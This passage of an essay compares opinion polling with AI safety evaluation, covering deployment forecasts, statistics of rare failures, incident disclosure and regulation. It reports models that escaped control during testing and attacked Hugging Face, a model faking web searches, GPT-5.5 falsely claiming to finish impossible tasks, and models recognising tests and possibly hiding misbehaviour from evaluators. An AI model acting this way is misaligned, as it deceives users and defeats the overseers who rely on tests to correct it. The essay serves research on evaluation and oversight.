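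Most opinion questions have no such check either. Pollsters ask what people think about immigration or health care, and no vote reveals the right percentages. Pew Research Center's *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us* says that "we don't know for sure how accurate issue polling is". To estimate how much the 2020 errors would matter, the Center weighted its surveys in two ways, once to match Joe Biden's real lead of 4.4 points and once to give him a false lead of 12 points. Across 48 questions about issues, the answers changed by less than one point on average and by three points at most. But the estimate assumes that the Trump voters who answer surveys think like those who don't. If people who distrust institutions also avoid pollsters, a poll about trust could be badly wrong and the exercise would not show it.

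Pollsters can also ask about facts that the government already measures. In June 2021 Pew Research Center asked 10,606 adults questions on 26 such topics, and its estimates differed from the official figures by an average of 4 percentage points. Its estimate for vaccination was 67%, against an official 66%, but 53% of respondents said they had a retirement account, compared with 32% in government data. Pew argues that these comparisons are a better test of issue polls than elections are, because issue polls cover all adults and don't depend on guessing who will vote. Most of the official figures also come from surveys, so they contain errors too.

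Records of how people use a released model could provide a similar check for AI evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's attempt at such a check. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A judge model then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

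The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7 of the 13. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though, the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

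This is still a weaker check than an election, because the same judge model graded both the forecasts and the outcomes. A judge that misses half of all deceptive replies will do so both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half what they should be. The data also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

Even a perfect judge would struggle with rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, this is the chance that a check of 300,000 conversations finds no case:

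(1 − 1/1,000,000)^300,000 = 74%

Incidents can reveal failures that such samples miss. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped its control and attacked another AI company. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports the following month, about as quickly as the SSRC's committee reported on the 1948 polls. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary system for disclosing model misbehaviour, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months.

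An incident shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR searched public documents and found 24 incidents with enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference could reflect how much each company publishes, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. To turn incidents into rates, readers would need to know how many tasks the models had performed and how thoroughly each company had looked for problems.

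METR also notes that public accounts of incidents often contain very little information, which makes the incidents harder to grade and interpret. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what an AI agent did, along with records of the system and its tools, and give them to investigators on request. The British polling inquiry of 2015 succeeded partly because it had equivalent records, the individual answers from all nine firms. Like pollsters, evaluators can also publish a forecast before the outcome is known and report the error afterwards. However, they would need developers to supply the outcomes, whereas election results are public.

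### Training towards the test

If a political party knew which thousand people would answer a poll, it could spend its whole campaign on them, and the poll would show a surge in support that the election would not. Random sampling prevents this because nobody knows in advance whom the pollster will call. AI developers, however, often know what a test contains, and they can keep training a model until its score improves.

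Training towards a test can be legitimate. If a model helps people make weapons and its developer trains it to refuse, its higher score may reflect a real improvement. But the model may have learned to refuse only requests that resemble the test, and the score could be the same in either case.

Models can even pick up such habits without training on a test's questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer, although they never mentioned being tested. Something similar could happen by accident, because developers train models on public text that includes discussions of evaluations.

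Pollsters protect themselves by drawing a new sample for each poll. Evaluators can write new questions, or keep some questions private and compare scores on the private and public ones. These methods detect a model that has memorised particular answers. They work less well if the model has learned what tests look like in general, because new questions in the same style give it the same clues.

### Models that recognise a test

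OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports selected findings from Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage. In 22.1% of samples, GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. The rates for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. In the test that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the rate was 52%, compared with none in the control condition.

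The model may have scored near-perfectly in that test because it had no tendency to underperform, or because it suspected that someone was checking. The 52% includes only suspicions that appeared in the model's written reasoning, so the true figure could be higher.

Pollsters have a similar problem, social desirability bias, in which people sometimes change their answers to make themselves look better. In Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 77% of adults said they had voted in the 2020 election, but only 66% had. Some respondents probably claimed to have voted when they hadn't, although politically active people are also more willing to take surveys. Stanford researcher Jon Krosnick considers the effects of this bias in polls "pretty small", according to Straight Arrow's *Inside America's political polling problem*.

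The bias can be much larger in models. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which models answered personality questionnaires with varying numbers of questions. GPT-4's answers shifted towards desirable traits by 1.2 standard deviations of human answers, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

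Repeating a test does not average this bias away. In a poll of 1,000 people, some may hide their views and others may not, and those who do may have different reasons. An evaluator who runs 1,000 trials is questioning the same model each time, so one habit can distort nearly all of them. Take an invented model that misbehaves in 10% of situations when it does not suspect a test and in 1% when it does:

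obvious test, suspected 99% of the time: 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.1%

ordinary use, suspected 5% of the time: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 1% = 9.6%

The 99% and 5% figures are realistic. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests and wrongly flagged 5.4% of real conversations. But a model that can spot tests when asked to may not do so unprompted. On tests for scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues its own goals, GPT-5.2 wrote that it suspected an alignment test in 26.8% of trials.

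Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reviews the evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that suspicion made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that it reduced covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

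Apollo's results also show that a model more suspicious of being tested does not always look better. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

The British inquiry tested the theory of "shy Tories" by comparing polls with surveys done in other ways, including face to face. Evaluators can similarly compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests, realistic simulations and real use. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, the judge suspected a test 5.1% of the time, about as often as in real conversations. If a model behaves equally well in all three settings, suspecting a test probably has little effect on its behaviour.

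Evaluators may not be able to rely on models' written reasoning for long. Fortune (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's new model Astra revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. After reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell from pre-release tests whether this has happened unless they have deep access to a company's internal systems.

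### Who controls access

Anyone who can pay for interviews can poll American or British voters, and no party can stop them. That is why two academic surveys could contradict nine polling firms in Britain in 2015. An AI developer, by contrast, decides who may test an unreleased model, for how long and in which version.

AI evaluators depend on the developer to supply the model, and even a cooperative developer can provide the wrong version. Pollsters can misjudge who will vote, but they do not face this risk because they do not get their respondents from the candidates. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI then strengthened them. However, the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem, so the institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's system card discloses this, but readers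 still had no independent confirmation of those safeguards.

Outsiders have more freedom once a model is public. Phan and colleagues, for example, could run Anthropic's political test on Claude and publish a lower score than Anthropic had. The main obstacle then becomes money. Running HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of processor time, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free. Public access also comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

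Outsiders can make forecasts without a company's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to share. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. But only OpenAI had the records of real use needed to calculate those errors, so an outside evaluator who published a forecast might never learn whether it was right.

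Having several independent evaluators still makes sense, as in polling, but openness cannot depend as heavily on goodwill as it does there. When a pollster refuses to share data, others can question the same voters, but a developer that refuses access to an unreleased model may leave evaluators with no other evidence.

### Models change faster than institutions

AAPOR made disclosure mandatory 39 years after its founding. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, 11 weeks later. At that pace, a company would release about 185 models in 39 years.

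A model can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI had changed system prompts and other settings in the meantime. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 compares the model with the latest versions of older ones, whose scores may differ from those published at launch. A reader who compares scores from two reports could therefore mistake the effect of revising an older model for an improvement in a new one.

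AAPOR was slow to write rules mainly because its members could not agree on what good research was, not because rules take decades to write. The SSRC's committee published its findings on the 1948 polls in 55 days. AAPOR's formulas for response rates have survived the arrival of mobile phones and online surveys because they do not depend on how the pollster reaches people. A rule that evaluators must state the exact model version, the dates and the number of attempts would last in the same way, while a rule that requires a particular test or passing score would need frequent revision.

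Abdu and Jacobs note that small groups of companies began writing technical standards in the 1980s as an alternative to the traditional bodies. These groups worked faster because they consulted fewer people, but their standards reflected a narrower set of interests.

### The cost of being wrong

A wrong poll mostly embarrasses the pollster, and a small error in an issue poll may not matter at all. Pew Research Center gives the example of a 2021 poll in which 15% of adults wanted less spending on policing in their area. If the true figure were 11% or 19%, this would still be a minority view. A small error matters much more in a safety evaluation of a rare but serious harm.

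Clean results provide less reassurance than they seem to. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

A model that passes all 1,000 trials could still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, all of them similar to real use.

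An AI evaluation can also cause damage while it is running. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, whereas a poll can do little harm to the people who answer it. Evaluators therefore need rules for containing a model during a test, and polling offers no precedent for them.

Voluntary disclosure may be too weak when so much is at stake. In 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote posts on several websites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks but did not tell the public while it faced criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. Fortune reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

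Legal reporting duties can also leave gaps. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that incident reports under the European Union's code go to regulators, not to the public. The code's categories also do not clearly cover misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm. Polling's history shows why such failures deserve attention. Gallup's error was larger in 1936 than in 1948, but nobody investigated it because he had named the right winner. A rule that requires reports only after serious harm would repeat that mistake.

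Disclosure is still necessary, since nobody can investigate a failure they don't know about. But AAPOR never had the power to stop a pollster from publishing, and even France's polling commission can only order corrections. Regulators of dangerous products have needed stronger powers.

### Medicines, aircraft and cars

Researchers from universities and from AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws three lessons from industries whose failures can injure people: tests should track real risks, measurements should improve over time, and lasting institutions need funding.

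In these industries, testing happens in stages. Drug companies must complete laboratory work before they involve vulnerable patients, and engineers simulate a new aircraft before anyone flies it. OpenAI has tried a similar approach with AI agents. Williams and colleagues used a model to generate realistic responses to an agent's commands, so that the agent could not damage real systems. Another model, used to distinguish the simulated work from real work, labelled the simulated work as real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

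Monitoring then continues after release. In the United States, an official database of adverse events helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. Officials issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports can also improve later tests. After a database of medical devices showed failures linked to race, US health officials issued guidance on including a wider range of people in trials. AI companies could likewise add each newly discovered failure to the tests for the next model.

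The definition of safety can change too. The car industry at first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, so attention turned to seat belts and how well a car protected its occupants in a crash. European rules later covered the safety of pedestrians and cyclists too. AAPOR kept its formulas stable so that results stayed comparable, which makes sense for a response rate. But evaluators may need to revise what they measure for a disputed idea such as "harmlessness", and retest old models when they do.

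Car regulators also have real power. A 1966 law led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose monitoring had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. The agency itself estimated in 2015 that 613,501 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012. The law cannot explain all of that figure, which starts six years before it, but the benefit is still much larger than anyone has shown for disclosure in polling.

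These precedents fit AI badly in other ways. Regulators can ask whether a medicine works for the particular conditions it treats, but companies design general-purpose models for an enormous range of uses, and the same input can produce different outputs. Some risks, such as an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, may develop only over months. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. A company can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has published.

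Polling is a better guide when a product has too many uses to test one by one. An evaluator can draw a random sample of real conversations, as a pollster samples voters, without listing everything people might ask. Random sampling will not find the rarest dangers, so evaluators also need deliberate attacks and incident reports.

### When a test takes the place of a standard

AI also differs from cars and medicines in whether standards or evaluations come first. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in other industries people first agree on a standard, then evaluate whether products meet it. In AI, companies and researchers publish evaluations before any agreement exists, and policymakers come to treat the evaluations as if they were the standard, a confusion Abdu and Jacobs call "the standards metaphor".

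NIST defines a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. An AI evaluation may be technical without meeting the rest of this definition. A company could write 500 questions about child safety, find that its chatbot scores 99%, and announce that the chatbot is safe for children, even though no paediatricians, parents or regulators had agreed that the questions cover the main dangers or that 99% is good enough. If the chatbot scored poorly, the company could choose a different test.

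Calling an AI safety test a standard hides decisions about whose safety counts, which languages to include and how much risk is acceptable. It also shifts authority from specialists in fields such as privacy and civil rights to AI experts.

Comparisons with other industries can also serve a company's interests. Abdu and Jacobs cite Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI testing was much less developed than aircraft and car testing, and called for more funding for measurement. They read his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation. But Amodei's description was accurate, and Weidinger and colleagues use the same comparison to argue for stronger institutions. Immature tests are a good reason not to rely on a passing score, but regulators could still require companies to keep records, report incidents and give inspectors access.

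Abdu and Jacobs do not think making evaluations look more like standards would solve the problem, because it could give weak tests even more authority. They want agreement on standards first, with experts in the relevant harms and representatives of the public taking part. They offer little evidence that this would produce better tests, and broad consultation could be too slow for models that change every few months. To reduce the delay, a broad group could decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, and evaluators could update the questions more often.

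Polling offers little help in deciding what a safety evaluation should measure or what score is enough. AAPOR's members wrote their code without representatives of the people they interviewed, and they avoided ruling on what makes a survey good. That was a reasonable compromise for polls, because voters still choose the government whatever the polls predict. But a safety evaluation can influence whether a company releases a model, and the people exposed to the risk usually have no say in what the test measures or what score is enough.
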